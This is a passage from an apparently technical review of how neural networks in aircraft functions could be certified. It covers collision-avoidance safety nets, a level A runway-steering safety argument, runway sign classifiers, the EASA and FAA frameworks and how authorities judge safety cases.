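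Fenn and colleagues point out that many such filters are themselves learned, so assuring them poses the same problem as assuring the original network. A filter can also miss an image that resembles the training data but still causes the network to err. For these reasons, the designers of a taxiing system that Cima and colleagues describe did not rely on their autoencoder for safety. Their monitor also stops the airplane if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far from the centreline, or if the output of a conventional vision program differs significantly from the network's. A NASA study of a similar centreline system by He and Schumann combined a run-time monitor with statistical analysis of the network, aiming to meet EASA's objectives.

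Cima and colleagues still consider filters for unfamiliar inputs essential, because a network's measured performance means little without them. They would assign a high assurance level to the network, the filter and the tracking software together, and would not accept an external monitor as a reason to lower it.

### Networks that fail together

Three copies of the same frozen network make the same mistakes, so majority voting among them protects only against hardware faults.

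Separately trained networks do better, but even a small overlap in their errors makes a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose each of three networks is wrong on one image in 1,000, and a tenth of those errors come from images that mislead all three, such as a runway hidden by glare. The majority would then be wrong on at least one image in 10,000, more than 30 times as often as if the networks failed independently.

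Disagreement between different networks can still be a warning, since Cima and colleagues expect them to behave differently on unfamiliar data. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned from similar images. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network has the same weakness. Satellite navigation is more independent, because glare doesn't affect it.

### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

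Monitors have to recognise errors as they happen. When a network imitates a lookup table, developers can find every error at the table's entries before the aircraft flies. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a detailed study of this approach for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance systems. They build a safety net as follows:

1. They train the networks on every entry in the table. They want the networks to memorise it, so they hold nothing back for testing.
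2. They run the trained networks on every entry and record each wrong advisory.
3. They store the correct advisories for those entries in a smaller table, the safety net.
4. In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest entry. It uses the stored advisory if the safety net has one, and otherwise asks the network.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
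| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit in the memory of a current flight management computer, and both are fast enough, since ACAS X updates its advice only once a second. The safety net for VerticalCAS is large mainly because of how the software stores it. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB.

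The safety net fixes every mistake the network makes, so a better network makes the system smaller but no more correct. The study argues that this design directly meets several of EASA's objectives. For example, EASA wants a limit on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs than on its training data. Here the difference is zero, because the network only receives entries that the developers have already checked.

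That guarantee depends on the rounding. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced, so rounding could shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The original systems interpolate between entries and might give different advice. The earlier ACAS Xu safety net, which researchers built with solvers in 2021, covered whole regions between entries. It handled a narrower set of encounters, and its corrections took up 162 kilobytes, compared with about 122 megabytes for the network.

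The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real ones. HorizontalCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would require about 1.2 billion entries per network, over 20,000 times as many, so a safety net for the real system would be considerably larger. Developers cannot build such a safety net for a network that finds runways in camera images, because no table of correct answers exists for it.

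## Complete arguments worked out for aircraft functions

Proofs, tests, hazard analyses and monitors each support part of a safety claim, and an applicant still has to combine them into one argument. In July 2026, Paul and other GE engineers published an attempt to do this for a level A function. The FAA sponsored the study, but it carries a notice that it is not FAA policy, and the system it examines is hypothetical.

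### Steering along the runway

After touchdown, the system lines up the airplane's nose with the centre of the runway while the airplane slows to a stop. The team suggests it as a backup for when the crew is incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. They chose it from four candidates by weighted score. The complexity of the AI, an existing implementation and suitability for publication each had the top weight of 9, while the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. Those weights made sense for a project meant to test a form of argument, but they left the team with little evidence to use in it.

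The system works as follows:

1. Cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing photograph the runway, and software in the camera units simplifies the images.
2. Each camera feeds its own perception unit. A filter there rejects unsuitable images, and a frozen neural network estimates two quantities from the rest. The crosstrack position d is the airplane's distance to one side of the centreline, and the heading angle θ is the angle between the airplane's long axis and the centreline.
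3. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates with other sensor data and decides how to correct the airplane's path.
4. The autopilot carries out the correction.

In one version a pilot can override the autopilot, and in the other no human supervises it. The authors assume level A for both because a failure could be catastrophic.

### One camera and one runway

The images and the network came from earlier research. The images were recorded once per second in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, from the right wing of a simulated Cessna Caravan moving along a single runway at Grant County International Airport. The study therefore has no images from the nose or left-wing cameras or from a real aircraft.

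Before training, the researchers cropped out the sky and the airplane's nose, shrank each image to 128 by 256 grey pixels and divided it into 128 square boxes. They replaced each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which left a picture of 8 by 16 values. They then shifted the values so that every picture had the same average brightness. The network takes these pictures as input and has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, followed by two outputs.

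The researchers trained separate networks for four lighting conditions and a combined network for all four. The GE study uses the combined network. Each error below is the sum of the mean squared errors of the two outputs.

| Lighting | Training images | Test images | Error of the combined network | Error of a network trained only on that lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 6,588 | 3.23 | 2.32 |
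| Afternoon | 44,879 | 6,595 | 3.73 | 3.27 |
| Overcast | 44,544 | 6,561 | 2.73 | 1.17 |
| Night | 45,118 | 6,652 | 15.74 | 21.59 |
| Total | 179,327 | 26,396 | | |

The combined network's error is four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. Night has slightly more training images than any other condition, so a shortage of them can't be the reason. Networks trained on a single daytime condition did far worse at night, with errors between 69 and 103.

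These figures are hard to relate to a hazard because they combine position error with angle error, so they don't show how far the airplane might be from the centreline. If position is measured in metres and its error accounted for the whole night figure, the typical error would be about 4 metres. An average also doesn't show the worst cases, which matter most at level A.

The earlier researchers had simplified the images so they could analyse the network with Marabou, a solver of the kind used on the ACAS Xu networks. A network this small is a good candidate for proof, but the GE study doesn't include a proof.

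The simplification also weakens the input filter, because the camera units even out brightness before the filter can reject an image for being too dark.

### Hazards and requirements

The team carried out a functional hazard assessment and listed failure conditions for the whole system, the three perception units together, and a single network.

| Where | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
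| Whole system | Loss of sideways steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect sideways steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| All perception units | Loss of correction data from every unit | The flight management system may be unable to find the path |
| All perception units | Hazardously misleading correction data | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
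| One network | Noise, tilt or stretching in an image changes the answer | Incorrect correction data |
| One network | Inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example after a camera is recalibrated | The filter rejects the image and the network gives no answer |

The paper rates all six as catastrophic and says that the list is incomplete. The list omits the case where a network gives a wrong answer to an ordinary, undistorted image, although the paper discusses that failure at length and it shaped the argument more than any other failure.

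Four example requirements follow from the assessment:

1. The perception unit shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing.
2. The network shall compute that angle when it receives a filtered image.
3. The training data shall include examples of every known natural variation in the input that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions.
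4. The flight management system shall announce a failure when the correction data from all three inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

The requirements do not include computing the crosstrack position. Suppose the airplane is rolling parallel to the centreline, 8 metres to its left, so the correct heading angle is zero. A network that reported zero for both angle and position would meet the first two requirements, but the airplane would stay 8 metres off centre.

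Even the heading requirements are too weak to test. They set no limit on the error, so a network that was wrong by 20 degrees would still meet them by computing an angle. They also cover the approach, when the airplane is in the air, but all the training images come from an airplane moving along the runway.

Dalla Corte, working with Leonardo Helicopters on a different runway alignment system, proposes three numerical requirements that could help fill the gap: a global error limit, a local error limit and an operational tolerance. For the GE system, engineers would need to derive such limits separately for position and angle, based on how far the airplane can stray before it leaves the runway.

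The requirement on training data is more useful because it directly addresses distorted images. But a reviewer can check the data only against a list of known variations. Paul and colleagues call this requirement notional and leave its quality outside the scope of their work.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The core of the study is a reusable argument for each of the three Overarching Properties. Each argument consists of a claim that the component (the network and its input filter) has the property, a reason to believe the claim, and premises that need evidence. The table states the premises in plain words and compares them with what the study provides.

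| Property | Premise | What the study provides |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements capture everything the stakeholders need | Example requirements that omit crosstrack position |
| Intent | Engineers can verify the requirements | No error limits to verify |
| Intent | The training data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples | Simulated images of one runway, with no reported check for bad samples |
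| Intent | The network receives only inputs within its intended scope | A filter in the design, but no rule for what it should reject |
| Correctness | Developers trained the network properly on the intended data | A description of the data and the training |
| Correctness | Qualification data represent the operating conditions | No separate qualification data |
| Correctness | The trained network meets its requirements on those data | Average errors, with no limit to compare them with |
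| Correctness | The version installed on the aircraft also meets them | No installed version |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | Two conditions for the network, in an admittedly incomplete list |
| Innocuity | A requirement on the component, or on one that uses its output, mitigates each condition | The training-data requirement and the disagreement alarm |

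Only the description of the training comes close to supporting its premise. The error figures and hazard tables begin to support three or four others, and the remaining premises are statements of what an applicant would have to show. The paper aims only to identify the right premises and leaves the evidence to whoever builds a real system.

The premises about data require qualification data, which the applicant uses to verify the finished component, to be logically separate from the data used in development. Otherwise developers could tune the network to pass. Gariel and colleagues, whose example is a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, ask for the two sets of data to come from at least separate flights and would prefer an independent party to collect the images. The GE study's test images come from the same simulated runway as its training images, so even a perfect score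 on them would be little evidence of how the network performs at another airport.

### Why Innocuity needed the flight management system

Nobody can reliably identify the parts of a network that its requirements don't call for, so Paul and colleagues argue for Innocuity by contradiction. If an unrequired part could have an unacceptable impact, it could cause a failure condition. But the safety assessment has identified every failure condition, and a requirement mitigates each one, so no such part can exist.

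The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion holds only if the safety assessment is complete. The authors concede that this is hard to prove for a system that operates in the real world.

In the team's earlier version of the argument, requirements on the component itself had to mitigate every failure condition. This no longer worked at level A, because a network can give a wrong answer to a clear, ordinary image. The perception unit can't detect the error, since it has no information about runways beyond what the network learned in training. No developer could meet a requirement that "the network shall not be wrong".

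The premise was therefore widened so that a requirement on a downstream component can satisfy it. The design has three cameras and three networks so that the flight management system can compare several estimates, which a single perception unit cannot do. The perception unit's developers have to show that the downstream requirement exists and is sufficient. The flight management system's developers show separately that their system meets it.

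I think this is the study's most useful result.

It places the safeguard where the information is available, and it reveals a requirement for the surrounding system that studying the network alone would not have shown.

### When three networks agree on a wrong answer

The safeguard itself is weak. Suppose the airplane is 6 metres left of the centreline, and the three networks report the following distances.

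| Nose | Left wing | Right wing | Does the alarm sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 m | −4 m | Yes, after 10 cycles |
| 6 m | 6 m | 1 m | No, if two matching estimates count as agreement |
| 6 m | 1 m | 1 m | No, and a majority vote would choose the wrong value |
| 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | No, and nothing in the comparison looks wrong |

The last row is the most serious. The three networks could easily share an error if developers trained them on images from the same simulator and simplified the images in the same way. Darkness, glare or worn markings could then mislead all three at once. The requirements don't call for different training data, different network designs or a different kind of sensor.

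In the study's functional description, the flight management system also receives data from other sensors. A requirement to compare the networks' position estimates with satellite or inertial navigation would catch some shared errors, if those sources were accurate enough to tell the centreline from a point 6 metres away.

Another problem is that the requirement doesn't define how long a cycle lasts or how large a difference counts as disagreement. With ten cycles a second, the alarm would sound after one second. At one cycle per second, the image rate of the training data, it would take ten seconds, and an airplane rolling at 40 metres per second would cover 400 metres. If the networks disagreed for nine cycles, agreed for one and then disagreed again, the alarm might never sound.

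An alarm also can't steer the airplane, though a pilot who hears it may be able to take over. In the version without a pilot, the system only has to announce that it has lost its position. The hazard assessment rates loss of steering as catastrophic, so the alarm replaces one catastrophic failure condition with another. The input filters have the same drawback. If fog made all three filters reject their images, the flight management system would receive no correction data, and none of the four requirements covers what it should do next.

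### Existing standards for the surrounding components

Paul and colleagues apply the new arguments only to the networks and their filters. For the cameras, the flight management system and the autopilot, an applicant can use existing standards: DO-178C for software, DO-254 for electronic hardware and ARP4754 for the system. With this approach, which they call hybrid certification, the applicant does not need a new argument for components that authorities already know how to approve.

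The difficulties arise where the two approaches meet. The software that simplifies the images is conventional, so its developers would follow DO-178C. But if it picked the brightest pixels slightly differently in flight than it did during training, test results for the network might no longer apply. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that images are processed identically in development, qualification and flight, which is left to the conventional side to verify.

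A team could implement the alarm requirement perfectly, meet every level A objective of DO-178C and still deliver a flight management system that gives no warning when the networks share an error. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for checking the requirement itself, in the Innocuity argument and the system safety assessment.

### A battery monitor at level D

The team had first tried its arguments on a much less critical system. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) studies a backup supply that powers the flight data recorder for 10 minutes if the aircraft loses its main power. One neural network estimates the battery's charge, and another estimates how far the battery has aged. The monitor signals that the battery needs recharging when its charge falls to 30%, and replacing when its capacity falls to 70% of a new battery's. Loss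 of backup power would be a minor failure condition, which puts the system at level D.

The training data came from NASA laboratory tests on four lithium-ion batteries. The team trained the ageing network on three of them and tested it on the fourth. They trained the charge network on one battery and tested it on the other three.

The requirements are better than those in the runway study. One requires the monitor to request maintenance when health is below 70%, with a tolerance of ±1%, which a tester can check. But NASA stopped the experiments when the batteries had lost about 30% of their capacity, so the data end close to the threshold where the monitor must act. The authors warn that networks are unreliable outside their training data. The laboratory batteries also aged through constant charging and discharging, whereas a backup battery is idle most of the time.

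For level D, the team dropped the premises that the training data are free of malicious samples and that developers built the network from the intended data. They reasoned that training data correspond roughly to low-level requirements, which DO-178C doesn't require at level D. Most of the remaining premises would rest on test results and on reviews, such as one confirming that the qualification data represent the operating conditions. The team drew the arguments in Goal Structuring Notation and marked in red the goals that still had no evidence.

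Working through Innocuity made the engineers look for ways each network could fail, which changed the design. They concluded that the monitor needed protection around both networks so that it would never rely on them for inputs outside the range of the training data. Paul and colleagues also acknowledged that it may be impossible to guarantee that qualification data represent continuously varying conditions, such as temperature.

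### Two networks that read runway signs

A different team tried to stay within DO-178C. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed a workflow for level D, and *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) extended it to level C. The 2023 system finds airport signs in camera images so that the aircraft can warn the crew or brake automatically, for example before it crosses a holding position without permission.

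The system runs two networks side by side, which the team made as different as it could. One is a YOLOv2 network in MATLAB, trained on images from the FlightGear simulator, and the other is a Faster R-CNN network in Python, trained on images from X-Plane. Different people developed them. A monitor compares the type of sign each network reports and the box it draws around the sign, and blocks the output if they differ too much. The team argues that this arrangement lets the whole system reach level C with each network meeting only level D.

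The monitor measures how well the boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. It accepts any result of at least 0.32, which two boxes of equal size reach when they share about half of their area. The team chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A safety argument would also need to calculate the threshold from how wrong a sign's position could be before it caused a hazard.

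The team then went through 23 objectives that level C adds to level D.

- They met 14 directly, for instance by reviewing requirements and testing the networks.
- They covered 4 about the finished code by testing the networks in the development environment instead.
- They justified 5 by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. These include tracing low-level requirements and measuring structural coverage, neither of which works for a network.

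According to the detailed analysis, the architecture is the reason for only four of those five; traditional analysis could meet the last objective, coverage of the links between parts of the code, but the study left out work on source code.

The architecture can reasonably replace coverage if the networks rarely fail together, but Dmitriev and colleagues don't report how often they do. If both networks miss a sign in the snow, the monitor has no boxes to compare and the crew gets no warning. Training on two simulators removes one source of shared errors, but both simulators may fail to reproduce a dirty or partly hidden sign.

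The team also added a tool for checking data that tags each image with the requirements it satisfies, such as airport, weather, time of day and distance, and counts the images for each. One published listing covers 552 images, of which 48 show snow and 96 show fog. Reviewers can use these counts to see which requirements have few images, which would be helpful for the runway system too.

In applying DO-178C, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the data sets as high-level requirements and the trained network as the low-level design, while the GE team treats the training data as similar to low-level requirements. This matters at level D, where DO-178C requires checks on high-level requirements only. An applicant could skip the review of training data under the GE interpretation but not under the other. The stricter interpretation seems safer, since bad training data can cause the same harm at any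 level.

### The EASA and Daedalean projects

EASA and Daedalean worked through two larger applications together. Their first project, from July 2019 to March 2020, used a network that guides an aircraft to a runway from camera images. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used one that detects other aircraft. Their main product was a development process, which Cima and colleagues draw as a W:

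1. Engineers derive the requirements for the learned component from those for the system.
2. They collect, label and divide the data.
3. They choose the network designs, measures of success and training environment, and then train the network.
4. They evaluate the trained network on test data, and its failures go into the safety assessment.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
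6. They check independently that everyone used the data correctly, and finally verify the system's requirements.

Repeating the verification after conversion addresses a gap in the GE and sign studies, neither of which tested a network on an aircraft's computer. The second EASA project concentrated on ensuring that performance guarantees still hold when the network is moved to that computer.

Much of this is process evidence that supports product evidence. In the fourth step, for example, the independent check on data supports the test score. The projects didn't lead directly to an approval, and the second report includes a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of future approval.

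Daedalean also tested its landing system with the FAA, which published the results in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system was meant to assist pilots as a backup for navigation such as GPS, and in flight tests it identified runways both in and outside its training data. These flights support a claim that the system can help a pilot, but not a claim about catastrophic failure rates. The GE study has no comparable evidence from real runways.

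| Function | Level | Evidence | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to the runway centreline after touchdown | A | Hazard tables, example requirements and average errors on simulated images | A reusable set of arguments | No requirement for crosstrack position, and no protection against shared errors |
| Monitoring the flight recorder's backup battery | D | Laboratory data from four batteries, a hazard assessment and planned reviews | The arguments applied with two premises dropped | Some goals without evidence, and few data below the replacement threshold |
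| Recognising runway signs | C | Simulated images, traceable data and a monitor comparing two networks | 14 of 23 objectives met directly, 4 on the development version and 5 attributed to the architecture | No measured rate of shared errors |
| Visual landing guidance and traffic detection | High for the network, filter and tracking software together | Two worked examples, and flight tests of the landing system | A development process covering data, training and installation | No approval of either system |

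A new applicant could reuse only part of any of these arguments. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) compares Overarching Properties arguments for three machine-learning systems and reports that they have some things in common, but that their strategies differ with the technology and its use. For a second runway system, an applicant could probably keep the GE premises, but would need new data, new error limits and a new analysis of what could mislead all the cameras at once.

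## What certification authorities find difficult

An engineer at an aviation authority has very little to compare a custom safety argument with when deciding whether to accept it. For ordinary software, the engineer can check whether the applicant met each objective of DO-178C. An argument written for a single product has no such list of objectives, and learned flight functions have no service record from which the engineer could judge which arguments deserve trust.

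There is no standard for deciding whether proofs about a network's behaviour near its test images can make up for less testing. Suppose two companies want approval for a camera system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. The first has tested its network on 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. The second has tested only 3,000, also without a miss, but has used a solver to prove that small changes in brightness would not have hidden any of the aircraft. By the 3/λ rule, the first company can claim with 95% confidence that its system misses fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000, while the second can claim only fewer than 1 in 1,000. But the second company knows more about what its network does close to each test image.

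### How much is enough at each level

For conventional software, authorities can rely on the service record behind DO-178C's objectives for each level. For learned functions, they need another basis.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that the effort should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system. For example, a software tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. This principle is sensible, but it only ranks cases. An engineer can use it to conclude that level C needs more evidence than level D, but not to determine whether 3,000 encounters are enough for either.

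EASA's more detailed guidance has the same limitation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must put a numerical limit on how much a network's performance could differ on new inputs, but they define the performance measures themselves. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues treat how to meet EASA's objectives as an open question, since the agency prescribes neither tools nor processes.

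European regulators and the standards committees have so far declined to say what safety argument would be sufficient for the most critical functions. EASA will initially accept only applications in which the learned part contains no level A or level B items. The committee writing the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 couldn't agree on guidance for those levels, so the first edition will cover nothing more critical than level C. The level A system in the FAA-sponsored runway study would therefore fall outside both. Excluding these levels is a reasonable way to manage risk, but it postpones the decision for the functions where sufficiency is hardest to judge.

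### Adding up a proof, a test and a review

Most arguments combine types of evidence that can't be measured in a common unit. A proof covers every input in a small region, a test samples inputs from a large region, and a review of the training data shows that the team avoided certain mistakes.

One idea is to give each premise a probability and calculate confidence in the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs ten premises to be true, about as many as in the runway study, and the authority is 95% confident in each. If doubts about the premises are independent, confidence that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a single mistake would falsify all ten, and nothing else would falsify any of them, it is 95%. If no two premises can fail together, which is the worst case, it is 50%. The engineer rarely knows how the doubts are related, so the calculation usually can't narrow confidence further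 than 50% to 95%, even if everyone accepts the individual figures.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and showed that they can produce implausible results. Proponents, they found, usually supported a method with an example that gave a reasonable-looking answer rather than with a controlled experiment or a historical study. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to field a critical system.

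Conservative Bayesian inference could turn the second company's proof into an initial belief and update it with the 3,000 encounters, but someone would still have to choose how strong the initial belief should be.

A cruder check that requires no probabilities may be more useful. The engineer can ask what would remain if one piece of evidence turned out to be worthless. Without the proof, the second company would still have 3,000 clean encounters. But if those encounters came from the same few flights as the training images, both the test result and the proof would lose much of their value, because the proof only covers images close to the test images. The two pieces of evidence are therefore less independent than they look.

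### Whether reviewers can find the flaws

Few people know enough about aircraft, statistics, training data and proof tools to review a product-based safety argument alone. EASA advises other authorities to set up a group whose expertise includes certification, data, cybersecurity and human factors. It also suggests that they work out which evidence they can review directly and which needs independent assessment. An outside expert can help review a proof, for example, but the authority still has to judge how much of the safety argument depends on that proof.

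Safety cases can be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control system whose safety case may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. It describes reviewers searching such material for the argument and then sometimes commenting mainly on its presentation. Safety case writers also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

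In 2007, Tim Kelly proposed a review method intended to prevent this, and the GSN standard uses it. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument. They then check that it uses the notation correctly and is stated fully enough to follow, and only then try to defeat it. The last stage matters most for safety, but a tired reviewer can easily reach it with little time left.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found logical fallacies in real safety cases they surveyed for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. But a survey like this can't show what share of flaws reviewers miss. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known flaws in realistic cases and count how many each reviewer found.

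Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from the rules, and asked four models to review cases from healthcare, the automotive industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Some reviews identified real problems, but others contained invented ones or were too generic to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the results.

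All four models are now well behind the best available, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. The choice of measures is a more lasting limitation, because the team scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review can do well on all three while missing the one flaw that matters. None of the cases came from aviation. A model could already be worth using as an extra check that lists possible objections, since dismissing a false objection takes an engineer some time but a valid one might prevent an accident. The planted-flaw experiment would be needed before anyone relied on a model to confirm that an argument has no flaws.

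### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct. The danger came from design flaws that were decades old.

The safety case that BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier should have exposed the Nimrod fleet's flaws. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The ministry's team managed the work badly, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, didn't do its job properly. These failures stemmed from a widespread belief that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, which led people to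 treat the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general. He said that many were too long, that consultants wrote them without enough help from the people who operated the equipment, and that auditors checked how teams had produced them instead of whether they were right. In his view, teams tended to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined how it might be unsafe.

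The central criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe, even honest and competent engineers, look for evidence that supports that conclusion and give too little weight to the rest. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. She also objects that there is little evidence that safety cases work.

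Defenders of safety cases point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but make them shorter, have people who know the aircraft write them, and focus them on its main risks. The Nimrod's flaws had also persisted through decades of conventional airworthiness management before anyone wrote the safety case, so defenders say the accident is not evidence that a checklist would have done better. They add that an engineer can be just as biased when ticking off objectives as when writing a safety case.

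Goal Structuring Notation now has an extension for recording objections. A reviewer can attach a counter-argument to a claim, or a fact showing that the evidence doesn't support it, and mark the claim as defeated if nobody can answer the objection. In the camera example, a reviewer might attach "all 3,000 encounters took place in daylight" to the claim that the system works at dusk. The extension still depends on reviewers being willing to raise objections.

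Leveson's criticism seems right about motive but less convincing as a reason to give up written arguments. Engineers had to look for failures to make the Innocuity argument for GE's battery monitor, much as Leveson recommends. With learned systems, developers can also introduce the bias before anyone starts writing, by choosing the test images or reporting only the best of 20 networks. An authority can counter this by having someone other than the developers hold the final test data.

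### Treating applicants equally

If the authority accepts the second company's 3,000 encounters, the first company may reasonably ask why it paid for 30,000. A third company will want to know what the authority accepted, but that information may be in confidential correspondence.

The FAA handles new technology partly through issue papers, which record its agreement with one applicant on a difficult point. EASA has a similar document, the certification review item. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities publish more detailed versions for common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect.

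Early applicants can also help shape the rules. EASA developed much of its thinking about neural networks in two joint projects with Daedalean, which later supplied the network in one of the first systems to seek approval. Daedalean's chief executive said in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* that the framework the company had developed with EASA applied to any machine-learning process. Authorities do need to learn from others, and EASA published reports of the projects and opened its first guidance to public comment for ten weeks. Still, a competitor whose method doesn't fit the framework starts at a disadvantage.

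The obvious remedy is to give every applicant the same list, as EASA has done. When it received proposals to put neural networks in small airplanes, it issued a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that existing rules don't adequately cover. That condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires applicants to show compliance with each applicable objective in EASA's guidance. Fairness is thus one reason authorities return to checklists, even when they would like to judge each product on its merits.

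### Retraining and learning in service

An approval covers one version of a product. When developers change a few lines of conventional code, they can often show which functions the change affects and retest only those. When they retrain a neural network, they cannot treat any part of it as unaffected.

A retrained network can make fewer errors overall and still be less safe in some situations. Suppose the approved network is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images and the retrained one on 80. The retrained network may have corrected 70 of the old errors and made 50 new ones. If most of the new errors involve gliders, pilots who fly near a gliding club are worse off with the retrained network. An authority would therefore need to see the results for each condition and each hazard, and a comparison of the two networks' individual errors, as well as the totals.

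EASA's guidance requires developers to analyse the impact of any change to the aircraft's hardware and software or to the development environment, and earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over. Daedalean tests updates to its camera system before mechanics install them on the ground. EASA also wants applicants to explain how they will detect falling performance or changes in the input data in service. This monitoring could provide early warning, but it will also give developers a steady supply of new images and good reasons to retrain.

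If updates become frequent, repeating the whole approval each time will be expensive. An authority could instead approve a retraining procedure in advance, with fixed tests that every new version must pass. The tests would provide evidence about each version, but the approval would rest heavily on process evidence, because the authority would be relying on the procedure to produce acceptable networks that the authority had never examined.

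A controller that learns in flight is harder to certify, because nobody can examine each version before it flies. For now, the authorities exclude such controllers. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" ones, and will begin with learned systems. ED-324/ARP6983 will likewise cover only models that don't adapt. Built-in limits like those of the SCANN, or a run-time monitor with a trusted backup, could in principle support approval, since both stay fixed while the controller changes. Neither authority has yet said what it would accept for such a design.

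### European rules and the AI Act

EASA sorts AI systems by the role of the person using them, separately from the design assurance level. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it cooperates with one and can act under supervision, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. EASA sets out its expectations in concept papers. Issue 01 covered Level 1, and Issue 02, from March 2024, added Level 2.

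In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August. Developers can train a controller with reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before approval, so including the method doesn't imply permission to learn in flight.

The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is now turning them into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation blog, says the first proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and excludes online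 learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Some pilots want EASA to be stricter. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, considers black-box systems unsuitable.

EASA's proposal is also its response to the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these requirements don't apply directly to aircraft. Mondaq (2026) explains that for civil aviation, as for cars and trains, the EU introduces them through the sector's own legislation. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation for this purpose. Aircraft makers will therefore deal mainly with EASA's version of the requirements.

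A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's obligations for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, though EASA's own timetable matters more for aviation. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a function that only assists a user or improves performance isn't automatically high-risk if its failure creates no danger.

### The FAA and the industry standard

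The FAA started later and has worked from individual projects. Its roadmap contains principles instead of detailed rules: use existing safety processes unless they are clearly inadequate, begin with narrow functions of low criticality, and hold designers responsible for what their systems do. At meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for these characteristics and show that the system on the aircraft meets them. The examples below are invented and describe a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

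| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the correct answers in the development data | Within 300 feet in every stored case |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operating domain | No recommendation above the airplane's maximum altitude |
| Expected error | Statistical error in actual use | At most 200 feet on average |
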